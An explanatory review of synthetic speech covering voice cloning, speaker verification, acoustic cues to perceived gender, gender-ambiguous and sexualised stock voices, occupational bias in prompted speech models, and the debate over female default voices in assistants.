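# Choosing Voices for Synthetic Speech: Gender, Identity, Cloning and Anonymisation

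## How a synthetic voice is made and how machines recognise a speaker

A synthetic voice is computer-generated speech, used in phone assistants, navigation systems, audiobooks and screen readers. Listeners hear these voices much as they hear people, as male or female, young or old, from a particular region, and occasionally as someone they know. Choosing a voice therefore raises ethical questions about gender, resemblance to real people and consent. Engineers also use the same techniques to disguise real speakers and protect their privacy.

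A company that wants software to answer its customers' calls can buy speech from several vendors, each with a menu of ready-made stock voices. *Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls* (Girard, D'Avirro and colleagues, 2026) studied this kind of call using 48 stock voices, half of them female, with eight from each of six commercial systems. Unlike a written reply, which has no gender or accent, a reply in any of these voices has a pitch, a pace and a way of pronouncing words, and callers will draw conclusions from them. If the company doesn't choose a voice, it will get the vendor's default.

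### What speech carries besides words

Speech begins at the vocal folds in the larynx, which open and close many times a second. The rate at which they do so is the fundamental frequency, measured in hertz, and listeners hear it as pitch. The sound then travels through the throat and mouth (the vocal tract), which strengthens some frequencies and weakens others. Phoneticians call the strengthened bands formants. Speakers shift their formants constantly by moving the tongue, jaw and lips, and this is how one vowel comes to differ from another. The length of the tract, however, sets the range in which the formants can move. If one treats the tract as a plain tube, closed at the vocal folds and open at the lips, its resonances lie at

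F<sub>n</sub> = (2n − 1) · c / 4L

where c is the speed of sound, about 350 metres per second in warm air, and L is the length of the tube. A tube of 17.5 centimetres resonates at 500, 1,500 and 2,500 hertz, and one of 14 centimetres at 625, 1,875 and 3,125. Raising the pitch of a recording while leaving its formants in place therefore does not give the voice of a smaller person, and both properties affect the gender that listeners perceive.

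Other features depend more on habit than on anatomy. Voice quality (breathy, creaky, hoarse) depends on how the vocal folds close, which is partly physical and partly habit. Rhythm covers speed, pauses and syllable length. Accent depends largely on which sounds a speaker uses where. For example, a speaker of Castilian Spanish uses a "th" sound in words where a Latin American speaker uses an "s". Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues (2026), who organise a research contest in hiding speakers' identities, point out that a recording can also reveal age, health, ethnic origin and social position, which is why European data protection law covers it.

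Simon King, a professor of speech processing at the University of Edinburgh, stresses in the survey *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (2025) that these layers cannot be cleanly separated. Speakers use pitch and duration to shape the meaning of a sentence, and listeners use them to help recognise the speaker. No single control therefore lets an engineer change who is speaking without changing anything else.

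### Text-to-speech, voice conversion and cloning

A typical text-to-speech system first converts the text into the words to be spoken ("£1.99" becomes "one pound ninety-nine"), then predicts a compact description of the sound, and finally generates audio from that description. This is hard because the same text can be spoken in many ways. For example, "I like apples" can be stressed on any of its three words. Older systems learned something close to the average of all the possibilities, so their speech sounded flat. Current systems are generative and sample one plausible reading from the many they have learned, so the same sentence comes out a little differently each time.

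Voice conversion takes a recording and produces the same utterance in another voice. In the usual design, an encoder extracts the words, or a finer-grained estimate of the speech sounds, and discards as much information about the speaker as it can. A decoder then generates speech from that extract in the target voice. Many systems copy the timing of the original and shift its pitch into the target's range. Because the layers of speech overlap, traces of the original speaker often survive, a fault engineers call source speaker leakage. Leakage matters most when the target is a pseudo-speaker, an invented voice meant to hide who is talking.

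Voice cloning is defined by its goal, which is to make a synthetic voice that sounds like a particular person from a fairly small sample of their speech. Either technique can be used. King thinks the term probably comes from Junichi Yamagishi and collaborators, who built personal voices for people with motor neurone disease. Fraudsters have since used voice cloning too.

Early cloning systems adjusted the model itself to each new speaker. Most research systems now leave the model unchanged and give it a sample of the speaker's voice when generating speech, an approach known as zero-shot. Qwen3-TTS, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, is one example. *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes its parts in detail, and it works roughly as follows.

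1. The developers train the model in advance on a very large body of speech, here more than five million hours in ten languages. The model learns to predict how speech continues, given a text and the speech so far.
2. A user supplies about three seconds of the target speaker and a transcript. An audio codec, a network that compresses sound, turns the recording into audio tokens, which are whole numbers from a fixed list. One Qwen codec produces 16 tokens for each step of 80 milliseconds, so three seconds become about 600 numbers. The first token in each step mostly represents what the speaker is saying, and the other fifteen hold acoustic detail.
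3. The model receives the transcript, the tokens and the new text, and predicts the tokens that should come next. Recordings in the training data seldom change speaker in mid-sentence, so the likeliest continuation is one in the same voice.
4. The other half of the codec turns the predicted tokens back into sound.

Qwen3-TTS can also use a small network to reduce the sample to a speaker embedding, a list of numbers that summarises how a speaker sounds, and generate speech to match it. This is fast enough for live use, but using the full sample better preserves the speaker's melody and rhythm. The developers have released the models under a permissive licence, so cloning a voice from three seconds of audio no longer requires any company's cooperation.

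A three-second sample cannot contain everything about a person's speech, so the model fills in the rest from its training. King argues that a single embedding cannot reconstruct a speaker's identity, but can steer a model that is already able to produce that voice or a similar one. His evidence includes Microsoft's VALL-E, which also works from a three-second sample and fails to reproduce Scottish accents in its published demonstrations. VALL-E was trained on about 50,000 hours of speech, a hundredth of what Qwen3-TTS had, so newer systems may well do better, but the limit probably still holds for speakers whose way of talking is rare in the training data.

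### Where stock voices come from

King writes that commercial text-to-speech voices have traditionally come from professional actors recorded under studio conditions. A company now typically starts with a model trained on many speakers and adapts it with less than ten hours of one actor's speech. The resulting voice can be traced to one known person, who usually has a contract.

A developer can also blend speakers. *1000 African Voices* (2024), a project to widen the range of accents in English synthesis, used the simplest method, a weighted average of two speakers' embeddings:

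S3 = α · S1 + (1 − α) · S2

When α is 1 the result is the first speaker's voice, when α is 0 it is the second's, and values in between give a blend of the two. The project blended only people of the same gender, country and accent, and gained more than 200 additional voices. A plain average of two vectors is shorter than either, so the method in *Interpolating Speaker Identities in Embedding Space for Data Expansion* (2025) moves along the arc between them, which changes the direction but keeps the length constant. Another approach samples a new embedding from the whole range of voices that a model has learned, instead of blending two speakers. *An Attribute Interpolation Method in Speech Synthesis by Model Merging* (2024) classes both approaches as "speaker generation", the synthesis of speech in the voice of someone who does not exist.

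The newest source for a synthetic voice is a written description. Qwen3-TTS and the system in *VoiceDesigner* (2026) both accept one. The latter can also clone a voice from a sample or edit one on instruction, and its prompts can describe characters such as a princess, a wizard or a robot. For Parler, an earlier system that King examines, developers used automatic tools to label each clip in a large speech collection for gender, accent, pitch range and recording quality, then trained the model on descriptions made from those labels. A request for "a female speaker" therefore produces a voice like those the labelling tool classed as female. The voice is not based on a particular performer, although thousands of real speakers contributed to the training data. King complains that nobody has properly analysed which people are in the large public collections.

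### How natural synthetic speech sounds

King judges that synthetic speech can now sometimes pass for a human recording, a view he kept when he lightly revised his survey in November 2026. He rejects stronger claims. The developers of VALL-E 2 announced "human parity" in 2024, based on listeners' ratings on a five-point scale from many separate tests. Listeners rate each sample partly by comparison with the others in the same session, so scores from different tests cannot be compared directly.

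Girard and colleagues avoided that problem by making listeners choose between actors and synthetic voices. Actors had improvised customer-service calls, and six commercial systems spoke 120 of the actors' turns again in the same words. Each listener heard the customer, then two versions of the reply, one from the actor and one from a system. Some listeners chose which agent sounded more like a real person, and others chose which they would rather talk to. Systems indistinguishable from the actors would win half the time. The systems won 19% of the comparisons on sounding human and 36% on preference. The most preferred system, from the company Cartesia, was level with the actors on preference, at 49%.

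All the audio passed through a simulated telephone line, which hides some differences in sound quality and probably helped the systems. But the systems were also at a disadvantage, because they received only a transcript, with no context or direction on delivery. The 19% shows that a listener who hears both the human and synthetic versions can usually still pick out the person. It is a poor measure of how often a single synthetic voice on the phone would fool somebody, because people on real calls have no human version to compare.

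On both questions, the spread among a single vendor's voices was about three-quarters as large as the spread between vendors, so one voice is not enough to judge a system. The word "natural" is also ambiguous when a voice has an accent. In *How Should We Evaluate Naturalness for Synthetic Speech with a Foreign Accent?* (2026), 320 native speakers of English or Japanese rated accented synthetic speech under four sets of instructions, some about sounding human and some about fitting the context. Both the wording of the instructions and the choice of raters affected the ratings.

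### How a machine recognises a speaker

Speaker verification is the automatic judgement of whether two recordings come from the same person. The enrolment is a recording of a known speaker, and the trial is the recording being checked. A neural network converts each into a speaker embedding. Developers train this network to distinguish thousands of people using short clips, so that recordings of one person get similar embeddings even when the microphone, room or words differ.

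The usual measure of similarity between two embeddings a and b is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Real embeddings have a few hundred numbers, but two are enough to show how the score works. The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) point in nearly the same direction and score 24/25, or 0.96. The vectors (3, 4) and (4, −3) are at right angles and score 0. Length doesn't affect the score, so (3, 4) and (6, 8), which point in the same direction, score the maximum of 1.

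The system then needs a threshold above which it accepts the two recordings as one speaker. Suppose ten genuine speakers score 0.91, 0.84, 0.78, 0.73, 0.69, 0.66, 0.61, 0.55, 0.47 and 0.38, and ten impostors score 0.58, 0.49, 0.42, 0.36, 0.31, 0.27, 0.22, 0.17, 0.11 and 0.05. (The figures are invented for the example.) Moving the threshold has this effect:

| Threshold | Misses (genuine speakers rejected) | False alarms (impostors accepted) |
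|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| 0.40 | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| 0.48 | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| 0.60 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

No setting removes both kinds of error. A bank would put up with misses to keep impostors out, while a loudspeaker that picks someone's playlist can accept more false alarms. Researchers compare systems by their equal error rate (EER), which Tomashenko and colleagues define as the error rate at the threshold where misses and false alarms are equally frequent. Here it is 20%. The EER is 0% for a perfect system and 50% for random guessing.

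The EER on the standard test, VoxCeleb1, has fallen a long way. The test uses clips from YouTube videos of 1,251 celebrities. *Speaker Verification with Speech-Aware LLMs* (2026) reports 8.8% for the i-vector, an older statistical method, and 0.8% for ECAPA-TDNN, a neural network still in wide use. In *ReDimNet2+*, Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues (2026) cite a best published figure of 0.29% for a newer network, ReDimNet2, on whole recordings. They also show that the EER depends heavily on the audio. The public version of ReDimNet2 had an EER of 1.6% when they gave it only four seconds of each recording, and 7.2% when they degraded the clips with noise, filtering and phone-style compression. Further training on 63,934 speakers reduced these to 0.35% and 2.0%.

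Speaker recognition also becomes less accurate as time passes after enrolment. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Voiceprints to User Entities*, ran ECAPA-TDNN on recordings that people had made repeatedly in different places and states, and set the threshold so that about 2% of impostors got through. Within a day of enrolment, the system rejected 29.8% of genuine recordings and the EER was 9.7%, far above the 0.8% for the same type of network on celebrity videos. After about a year, it rejected 55.6% and the EER was 14.0%. An EER therefore describes how a system performs on a particular set of recordings, and can't be assumed to hold in other settings.

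Even so, King notes, machines have long outperformed people at telling speakers apart. Embeddings from verification networks mostly reflect low-level acoustic cues that depend on the shape of the vocal tract, and they largely miss accent and personal habits of intonation, which listeners do notice. A machine may therefore score two voices as far apart when a friend of the speaker would call them alike.

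## What makes a voice sound male, female or neither

Perceived gender is the gender that listeners attribute to a voice, whatever the gender of any person behind it. Listeners judge it very quickly. *Speaker Sex Perception from Spontaneous and Volitional Nonverbal Vocalizations* cites an experiment in which people could tell male from female speakers by a vowel fragment shorter than two cycles of the vocal folds, or less than a fiftieth of a second. A "female voice" is one that most of a given audience hears as female, and another audience may hear it differently.

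The performer's gender doesn't settle whether a synthetic voice sounds male, female or neither, and a voice blended from many speakers has no single performer. A product's name and its maker's description don't settle it either. Amazon gave Alexa a woman's name and a female default voice. Yet *Gender Ambiguity in Voice-Based Assistants* (Mooshammer and Etzrodt, 2022) describes a study in which 20% of participants labelled Alexa "neutral" or "different", and half talked about it without using any gendered words. *This is what a genderless AI voice sounds like* (MacLellan, 2019) points out that the makers of the major assistants called them genderless while giving them plainly feminine voices.

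### Pitch, formants and style

Pitch is the strongest single cue. Puberty lengthens the vocal folds more in men, to about 16 millimetres, compared with 10 in women, and longer folds vibrate more slowly. *Spontaneous Voice Gender Imitation Abilities in Adult Speakers* gives average pitches of about 120 hertz for men and 200 for women. Cinar and Kıbrıs (2023), in *Persistence of voice pitch bias against policy differences*, give overlapping ranges of 85 to 180 hertz for men and 165 to 255 for women, so a voice at 170 could belong to either.

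Pitch also varies with what the speaker is doing. *Assessment of Two Audio-Recording Methods for Remote Collection of Vocal Biomarkers*, a study of smoking and the voice, reports these averages in hertz:

| Task | Women | Men | Non-binary speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading aloud | 189 | 123 | 157 |
| Phone interview | 171 | 133 | 146 |
| Holding a vowel | 195 | 134 | 161 |

The gap in average pitch between women and men was 66 hertz when they read aloud and 38 hertz in the phone interviews. Among readers, the standard deviation was about 28 hertz for both women and men. If pitch follows a bell curve in each group, classifying every reader above 156 hertz as a woman and every reader below it as a man would be wrong about one time in eight.

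Listeners use more than pitch to judge a speaker's sex. They can still do it after researchers replace the voice with as few as three bands of noise, which removes most of the pitch. The formants, which are the resonances of the vocal tract, explain much of this ability. Men's vocal tracts average 18 centimetres and women's 15. In the simple tube model, these lengths give a lowest resonance of 486 hertz for men and 583 for women, a ratio of 1.2. Measurements of real vowels give ratios of about 1.15 to 1.2.

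Speaking style also affects how male or female a voice sounds. *Voice gender diversity* (Rosi and McGettigan, 2025), a review of 45 studies, reports that listeners generally hear greater variation in pitch and loudness as more feminine, but finds conflicting evidence on breathiness. There is less support for the popular belief, shared by the team behind Q, a voice discussed below, that a sharp "s" sounds female. In *Gender identity is indexed and perceived in speech*, listeners compared pairs of speakers for masculinity. Pitch and its movement affected their ratings, but the acoustic properties of the "s" had no significant effect.

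One estimate is that pitch and formants together account for 98.8% of the difference people perceive between male and female voices. This suggests that style matters little in most voices, where pitch and formants indicate the same gender. Style probably matters more when they don't, as designers of ambiguous voices intend.

### Gender-ambiguous voices

A gender-ambiguous voice is one that listeners do not reliably hear as male or female. The best-known example is Q, which the advertising agency Virtue Nordic, the festival Copenhagen Pride and several researchers presented in 2019. The sound engineers first tried to layer recordings of people of different genders, but this was too difficult. Instead, they modified one person's voice, whose pitch already lay between 145 and 175 hertz, to make four test versions. About 4,500 people rated the versions on a five-point scale from male to female.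 According to MacLellan, 50% heard the resulting voice as neutral, 26% as masculine and 24% as feminine.

Carpenter, who advised the team on research, calls Q a proof of concept in *Project Q*, and the survey shows no more than that. She says the respondents defined themselves as non-binary. Rosi and McGettigan found a few studies in which gender non-conforming listeners understood voice gender differently from cisgender listeners (people whose gender matches the sex assigned to them at birth), so the 50% may not hold for the general public. The middle of the scale is also ambiguous, because someone who picks it may mean "both", "neither" or "I can't tell". Some researchers now give listeners separate sliders for male, female and something else.

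Engineers have since looked for ways to generate such voices without the manual work Q required. *Generating Multilingual Gender-Ambiguous Text-to-Speech Voices* (2022) creates voices that belong to no real person, using only recordings of men and women. *Gender-ambiguous voice generation through feminine speaking style transfer in male voices* (2024) keeps a male voice but gives it a feminine speaking style. Research on non-binary people offers some support for both approaches. In one study, their pitch and formants fell between those of cisgender men and women. In another, they combined a narrow pitch range, which is typically masculine, with rising sentence endings, which are typically feminine. A voice can therefore be ambiguous because all its cues are intermediate or because some are masculine and others feminine.

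Neither method guarantees that a listener will hear a voice as ambiguous. In 2020, Mooshammer and Etzrodt made male, female and ambiguous versions of one synthetic voice by adjusting its pitch and formants, and pretested them on listeners. Each of 343 German speakers then heard one version, named Kim, talk about aeroplanes, penguins or love, which the researchers chose as masculine, neutral and feminine topics. On a five-point scale from male to female, the ambiguous voice averaged 2.82, close to the midpoint of 3. But only 20% of its listeners chose the midpoint, while 46% leaned male and 34% leaned female. About 90% of those who heard the male or female version chose the matching end of the scale.

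The topic itself did not significantly affect which gender people heard. But listeners who thought the topic feminine rated the ambiguous voice as more female than those who thought it masculine, with a difference of about two points between the extremes. Mooshammer and Etzrodt take this as evidence that context helps people decide the gender of an ambiguous voice. However, they asked for both ratings after the clip, so hearing the voice as female may equally have made the topic seem feminine.

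*Why do so many virtual assistants have female voices?* (Blakemore, 2024) describes an experiment in which participants consistently gave a gender-neutral voice a gender, even though they could answer that they were undecided. *New study! How visuals shape the way we perceive voice assistant gender* (2025) reports that listeners tended to hear Quinn, Apple's gender-neutral Siri voice, as female, and more so when they saw a woman's portrait at the same time.

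Acoustic and perceived ambiguity also affect whether people trust a voice. *Trust in gendered voice assistants*, published in 2025, reports a Dresden experiment with the same three voices, three topics and number of participants, who were almost certainly the same people. They rated how trustworthy the assistant seemed and whether they would adopt it. The analysis grouped participants by the voice they heard and, separately, by the gender they attributed to it. With either grouping, the ambiguous voice scored lower than the male and female ones on several measures. Even listeners who gave the ambiguous voice a gender did not respond to it as they would to a clearly male or female voice.

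The proposed explanation is disfluency, meaning that people think less well of things they find hard to categorise. If so, the penalty may shrink as such voices become familiar. The experiment couldn't test this, because each person heard one short clip and the participants were young (30 on average) and highly educated. Listeners considered the clearly male voice particularly secure and the clearly female voice more competent, whereas in older research on people, competence is associated with men, so this experiment doesn't support choosing a male voice to sound expert.

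### Defaults, menus and labels

Most people first hear a synthetic voice that someone else chose. Mooshammer and Etzrodt cite a 2019 estimate that around 70% of voice assistants offered only a female voice. Siri's default voice was long female in American English but male in some other languages. After criticism of female defaults, including in a UNESCO report, Apple (2021) announced that Siri would no longer have a default voice. New users would choose a voice when setting up their phones, and English speakers got two more voices.

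Apple also changed the menu, where users had previously chosen an accent and then "male" or "female". AppleInsider's *Siri gets two new voices, user choice at setup in iOS 14.5* explains that the new menu offered "voice 1", "voice 2" and so on. The voices still sounded male or female, and The Conversation's *Apple's Siri is no longer a woman by default* still described them as two male and two female voices. Apple no longer labelled them by gender and left users to judge by ear. It has since added the neutral voice, which a member of the LGBTQ+ community recorded.

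When a vendor doesn't label its voices by gender, people who use them often add their own labels. *RealityTest* (2026) used male and female speech from an OpenAI model whose preset voices have names such as Onyx, Nova and Echo. One researcher listened to the voices and classified three as male and six as female, so the labels reflect a single listener's perception. The study excluded Echo, which sounded neutral.

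Some menus now let users adjust a voice's style separately from choosing the voice. In *Apple finally lets you make Siri sound like you want*, Agarwal (2026) describes sliders for pace and expressivity in a test version of iOS 27, Apple's phone software. Godwin (2026) notes in *How to change Siri's voice* that the new options need the latest hardware. Because variation in pitch is a gender cue, a slider that makes a voice livelier may also make it sound more feminine to some listeners.

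### Voices chosen by a prompt

Some systems generate a voice from a written description instead of offering a list of voices. If the description doesn't mention gender, the model has to supply one. *Gender Bias in Instruction-Guided Speech Synthesis Models* (Kuan and Lee, 2025) tested whether models do this by occupational stereotype. The study gave four versions of Parler-TTS instructions such as "Act like a nurse", covering 109 occupations. Five phrasings, ten neutral sentences and ten takes of each produced 500 clips per occupation, which a classifier sorted into male and female. Because the models produced one gender more often even without an instruction, the study compared the results with those from control prompts such as "Act like a person".

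All four versions produced female voices for nurses, nannies, receptionists and midwives more often than in the control conditions. Three clearly shifted towards male voices for fishermen, plumbers and mechanics, but the shift was weak or absent in the fourth, Mini v0.1. Kuan and Lee tried to correct the bias by adding to the prompt, but the phrase "recognizing that this occupation can be male or female" often made male-leaning occupations lean female. Asking the model to pay attention to diversity helped in two versions but made several female-leaning jobs more female in Mini v0.1. A user who wants a voice of a particular gender should therefore ask for it explicitly.

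A different test found much less bias. *Who Gets the Mic?* (Puhach, Payberah and Székely, 2025) studied Bark, a model that picks a speaker itself if the user doesn't specify one. Bark read sentences such as "I work as a developer" ten times each for 26 professions. Its voices consistently matched the stereotype for four professions (mechanic, hairdresser, librarian and teacher) and went against it for three, with female voices for the CEO, the analyst and the cook. The other 19 got a mixture. Ten readings is a small sample, since a fair coin tossed ten times lands on the same side at least seven times in about a third of cases. But seven professions showed the same preference in two separate runs, and chance alone would produce one or two.

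Bark can infer gender from text. When a sentence began with a name such as David or Anna, the voice usually matched the gender of the name. The contrast with Parler-TTS may come from the models or their training data, but the tests also differed. For Bark the occupation was part of the script, whereas for Parler-TTS it was part of a description of the speaker, so the model had to generate a voice to fit an occupation such as nurse.

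Stereotypes also affect which gender models assign to a speaker. Liu, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Voice or Stereotype?*, played 180 passages in male and female synthetic voices to five models that take in and produce speech directly. The passages were in English, Spanish and Mandarin, on stereotypically masculine, neutral or feminine topics. When the models repeated a passage, the topic did not change the perceived gender of the output, but each model had only one output voice in the test, so there was little room for change. When the models had to name the speaker's gender in one word, the answers of all five shifted with the topic. Each step from masculine to neutral to feminine multiplied the odds of the answer "female" by 1.7 to 24, depending on the model. The worst model misgendered 90% of speakers whose topic clashed with their voice, and 2% of those whose topic matched. The five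 included GPT-4o-audio and Gemini 2.5, which are no longer current, and newer models may do better. A product with this fault could call a man "she" in a call summary because he had talked about nurseries.

### Sexualised voices and neutral words

Two voices heard as the same gender can present very different ideas of a man or a woman. *Sexualised synthetic personas encode and amplify gendered power asymmetries through voice* (Ross, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) studied ten stock voices from ElevenLabs, a company that sells synthetic speech. The company advertised six of them, three female and three male, with the words "flirt", "flirty" or "temptress" and names such as "The midnight enchantress" and "The velvet rogue". The other four, two female and two male, were presenters and narrators.

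Each sexualised voice read its own flirtatious script from the company's website and extracts from the Rainbow Passage, a standard text for testing speech. The presenters and narrators read only the Rainbow Passage. The 120 listeners, who lived in the United States or Canada, heard 30 clips and chose three adjectives for each from a list of 36. The list had equal numbers of positive and negative words, and equal numbers of dominant and submissive ones. Five words were sexual: exotic, flirty, intimate, seductive and sensual. For the six sexualised voices, these five made up the following shares of all the adjectives that listeners chose:

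| Text | Female voices | Male voices |
|---|---|---|
| Flirtatious script | 57% | 46% |
| Rainbow Passage | 36% | 18% |

Someone choosing at random would pick a sexual adjective 14% of the time, because five of the 36 words are sexual. With the neutral text, the male voices were only a little above chance, while the female voices were given sexual adjectives at more than twice that rate. When the script changed from flirtatious to neutral, the words chosen for two of the three male voices changed from ones like "seductive" and "creepy" to "confident", "serious" and "intense". For two of the three female voices, the most common words were "seductive", "sensual" and "intimate" whichever script they read. The flirtatious scripts differed from voice to voice, so the neutral text gives a fairer comparison between male and female voices.

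The sexualised female voices had almost the same pitch as the female presenters and narrators, averaging 205 hertz against 211. The sexualised male voices were much lower than the other male voices, at 70 hertz against 111. Sexualised voices of both genders spoke more slowly than the other voices, at 2.4 syllables a second against 3.8. Ross and colleagues suggest that breathiness and sighs made the female voices sound sexual despite the similar pitch, and the company's prompts for all three female personas asked for a "breathy" voice.

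These results show that sound can sexualise a voice even when the words do not. They can't fully separate the effect of style from that of the speaker, because no persona appeared in both a flirtatious and a plain version, and the voices also differed in accent and timbre. Three voices of each gender, the most popular in their categories, are also a small sample of what the company sells. *Exploring the Interplay Between Voice, Personality, and Gender in Human-Agent Interactions* (Hackney, Zangari and colleagues, 2026) has the same difficulty separating style from speaker. Its 388 participants could tell an extroverted synthetic voice from an introverted one when the voices were female, but not consistently when they were male. The study used only one voice for each combination of gender and personality, so this difference could come from the particular speakers.

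Across all the clips, listeners described the male voices with more dominant and positive adjectives, and the female voices with more submissive and sexual ones. Negative adjectives were about equally common for both. Ross and colleagues recruited many listeners who were attracted to their own gender, because earlier studies often left them out. Men attracted only to women were more likely than the other groups to describe the sexualised female voices in sexual terms, and less likely to describe them negatively. One listener from another group said a female voice resembled "a teenage boy's idea of what sounds sexy".

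### Three hard cases

Suppose a trans woman clones her own voice for use on the phone. Rosi and McGettigan found that listeners often hear gender-diverse speakers as falling between male and female, or as a gender other than their own, so some callers may hear her synthetic voice as male. Its perceived gender is then male for those callers, but this has no bearing on whether she is a woman. If a vendor puts her voice on a menu, the label "female" is true of her but could mislead a customer who wants callers to hear a woman, while "male" misdescribes her. A numbered menu avoids the problem. Automatic labelling makes it worse, because a classifier with only two gender categories would probably label her recordings "male", and a prompted model trained on them would learn to treat them as examples of men's voices.

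Adults can usually tell boys' voices from girls' even before puberty, when both have the same average pitch. Cartei and Reby (2013), in *Effect of Formant Frequency Spacing on Perceived Gender in Pre-Pubertal Children's Voices*, altered the formant spacing in recordings of two boys and two girls aged eight, across the range found in real children. Adults' judgements moved gradually from male to female as the spacing changed. Listeners will therefore hear a synthetic child's voice as male or female even if its designer considered only age, or as ambiguous if its formant spacing is in the middle of that range.

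Listeners in different countries can also hear the same voice as a different gender. Mooshammer and Etzrodt caution that findings on pitch and formants don't transfer easily between languages, and 29 of the 45 studies that Rosi and McGettigan reviewed used English speech. Pepper, a robot its makers intended to be androgynous, may be an example. Participants in an Irish study tended to match it with a female voice, while people in Japan perceived it as a boy. Its body probably influenced both judgements.

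Grammar can indicate a speaker's gender too. An English speaker can say "I'm tired" without revealing a gender, but a Spanish speaker has to choose between *cansado* and *cansada*. A gender-ambiguous voice that works in English would lose its ambiguity in Spanish with the first such adjective. Liu and colleagues wrote Spanish passages of about 80 words that avoid these forms, but an assistant that answers open questions would have to avoid them in every reply.

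## The case against female voices as the default

Through most of the 2010s, the leading voice assistants sounded female by default, and critics argued that this harmed women. The best-known version of their argument is *The Rise of Gendered AI and Its Troubling Repercussions*, an essay in UNESCO's 2019 report *I'd blush if I could*, by West, Kraut and Chew. The report's title is a reply that Siri used to give when a user called it a "bitch". Ramona Vijeyarasa, a law professor at the University of Technology Sydney, made a similar case in January 2026, with more emphasis on abuse and the need for legislation.

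Neither text sets the argument out formally, but it needs four premises:

1. People respond socially to a machine's perceived gender.
2. Assistants that serve and obey have mostly had female voices by default.
3. This strengthens stereotypes or encourages abuse, and so harms women.
4. Companies could choose other voices at an acceptable cost.

### Responses to a machine's perceived gender

*How AI bots and voice assistants reinforce gender bias*, a review from the American think tank Brookings, describes research by Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass of Stanford University in the 1990s. They found that people behaved towards televisions and computers much as they did towards other people, and responded to male- and female-sounding computers according to gender stereotypes. Nass and colleagues found that a voice alone was enough to prompt these stereotyped responses. Nass later wrote that most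 people hear female voices as helpful and cooperative, and male ones as authoritative.

These experiments date from a time when few people had talked to a machine. *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation* (Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri, 2024) reports a newer test with money at stake. Its 402 participants, all in the UK, played the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players decide separately whether to cooperate or defect. Players scored 70 points each if both cooperated and 30 each if both defected, but a player who defected against a cooperator scored 100. A label described each partner as a human or an AI bot, and as male, female, non-binary or without a gender. A program actually picked every partner's move at random.

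Participants also predicted what each partner would do, which let the researchers separate two reasons for defecting. A player who expects the partner to defect may simply be avoiding a loss. A player who defects while expecting cooperation is exploiting the partner. The published percentages, which combine human and AI partners, work out as follows:

| Partner's label | Cooperated | Defected, expecting defection | Exploited the partner |
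|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 59% | 21% | 20% |
| Male | 40% | 49% | 11% |
| Non-binary | 50% | 28% | 22% |
| No gender | 49% | 33% | 19% |

People cooperated most with female-labelled partners, but nearly half of their defections against these partners were exploitative, compared with 18% for male-labelled partners. The pattern was broadly similar with bots. Participants cooperated 55% of the time with female-labelled bots and 40% with male-labelled ones, and exploitation made up a larger share of defections against female-labelled bots than against any other kind of partner.

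A machine's gender label therefore affects how people treat it. The experiment gives less support to the idea that people single out female machines for exploitation, because partners labelled non-binary or genderless fared about the same. The male label was the exception, mainly because participants did not expect male partners to cooperate. Participants also read a label instead of hearing a voice, and the instructions said that each bot had to identify with a gender after its training, which real assistants do not do.

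Preece's *Gender, Political Persuasion, and Generative AI* reports an experiment in which 4,300 people spoke by phone with AI agents that tried to change their views on a political topic. The agents all had the same prompt, but each had a randomly assigned male- or female-sounding voice. The voice's gender made no overall difference to persuasiveness. But agents with female voices were less persuasive when they took positions that conflict with gender stereotypes, while agents with male voices were not. The agents were so lifelike that some participants may have responded as they would to a human caller.

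But stereotypes don't always have the expected effect. In the Dresden experiment described earlier, listeners rated the clearly female voice as more competent. The evidence suggests that people respond to a machine's perceived gender, but that their response depends on what the machine is doing.

### Which assistants have had female defaults

Siri, Cortana, Alexa and Google Assistant all launched with female-sounding default voices between 2011 and 2016. West and colleagues found that in 2019 Siri's default was still female in 17 of 21 languages, all except Arabic, British English, Dutch and French. Cortana and Alexa had no full male option. The companies relied on words such as "helpful" and "humble" to describe their assistants' personalities.

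Companies then began to change their defaults. By 2020, according to Brookings, Google was assigning voices at random and naming them after colours. Microsoft had added a male voice to Cortana but kept the female default, and Alexa's main voice was still female. Apple dropped Siri's default voice in 2021. ChatGPT offers a choice of voices with fairly neutral names such as Ember and Juniper, according to TechRadar's *Why are so many AI assistants female by default*. Vijeyarasa's statement that assistants "almost always default to female" therefore describes 2016 better than 2026.

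Female defaults can still appear without anybody choosing them. Kuan and Lee found that Parler-TTS tends to produce a female voice when asked for a receptionist's voice, so a business that uses it may reproduce the old pattern without noticing.

Synthetic voices in other jobs have often been male. West and colleagues report that the voices in early car navigation systems, which gave terse orders, were almost always male. Japanese brokerage firms used a female voice to read out share prices and a male one to confirm transactions. In Google's 2018–19 advertising for Duplex, a service that phones restaurants to book tables, a female assistant took the user's instruction and a male voice made the call. This division of roles supports the critics better than a count of female voices does, because it suggests that companies matched the gender to the status of the job.

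### How often people abuse assistants

Vijeyarasa writes that a 2025 study found up to 50% of exchanges between humans and machines to be verbally abusive. Carroll's *Are AI Agents Contributing to Gender Stereotypes?* says the study appeared in the *Journal of Development Policy and Practice* in August 2025. The figure is probably older. In Faggella's undated interview *Calling Siri Names?*, Sheryl Brahnam, a computer scientist at Missouri State University who examined logs of people's conversations with software agents, estimated that between 10% and 50% of interactions were abusive. The matching upper limit suggests that the 2025 article relied on her estimate, directly or through another author, but nobody has confirmed the link.

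Brahnam defined abuse broadly, to include both language that would be unacceptable between people and literal misuse of the interface, such as a student treating a teaching agent as something other than a teacher. A harmless conversation on the wrong subject could therefore count. The estimate also covered many kinds of agent, so it doesn't show that half of what people say to a female-voiced assistant is abuse.

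Other figures have limits too. Robin Labs, which makes assistants for drivers, found that at least 5% of interactions were sexually explicit and suspected that the true share was much higher. The Brazilian bank Bradesco counted 95,000 sexually harassing messages to its feminised chatbot in a year, but the rate can't be calculated without the total number of messages.

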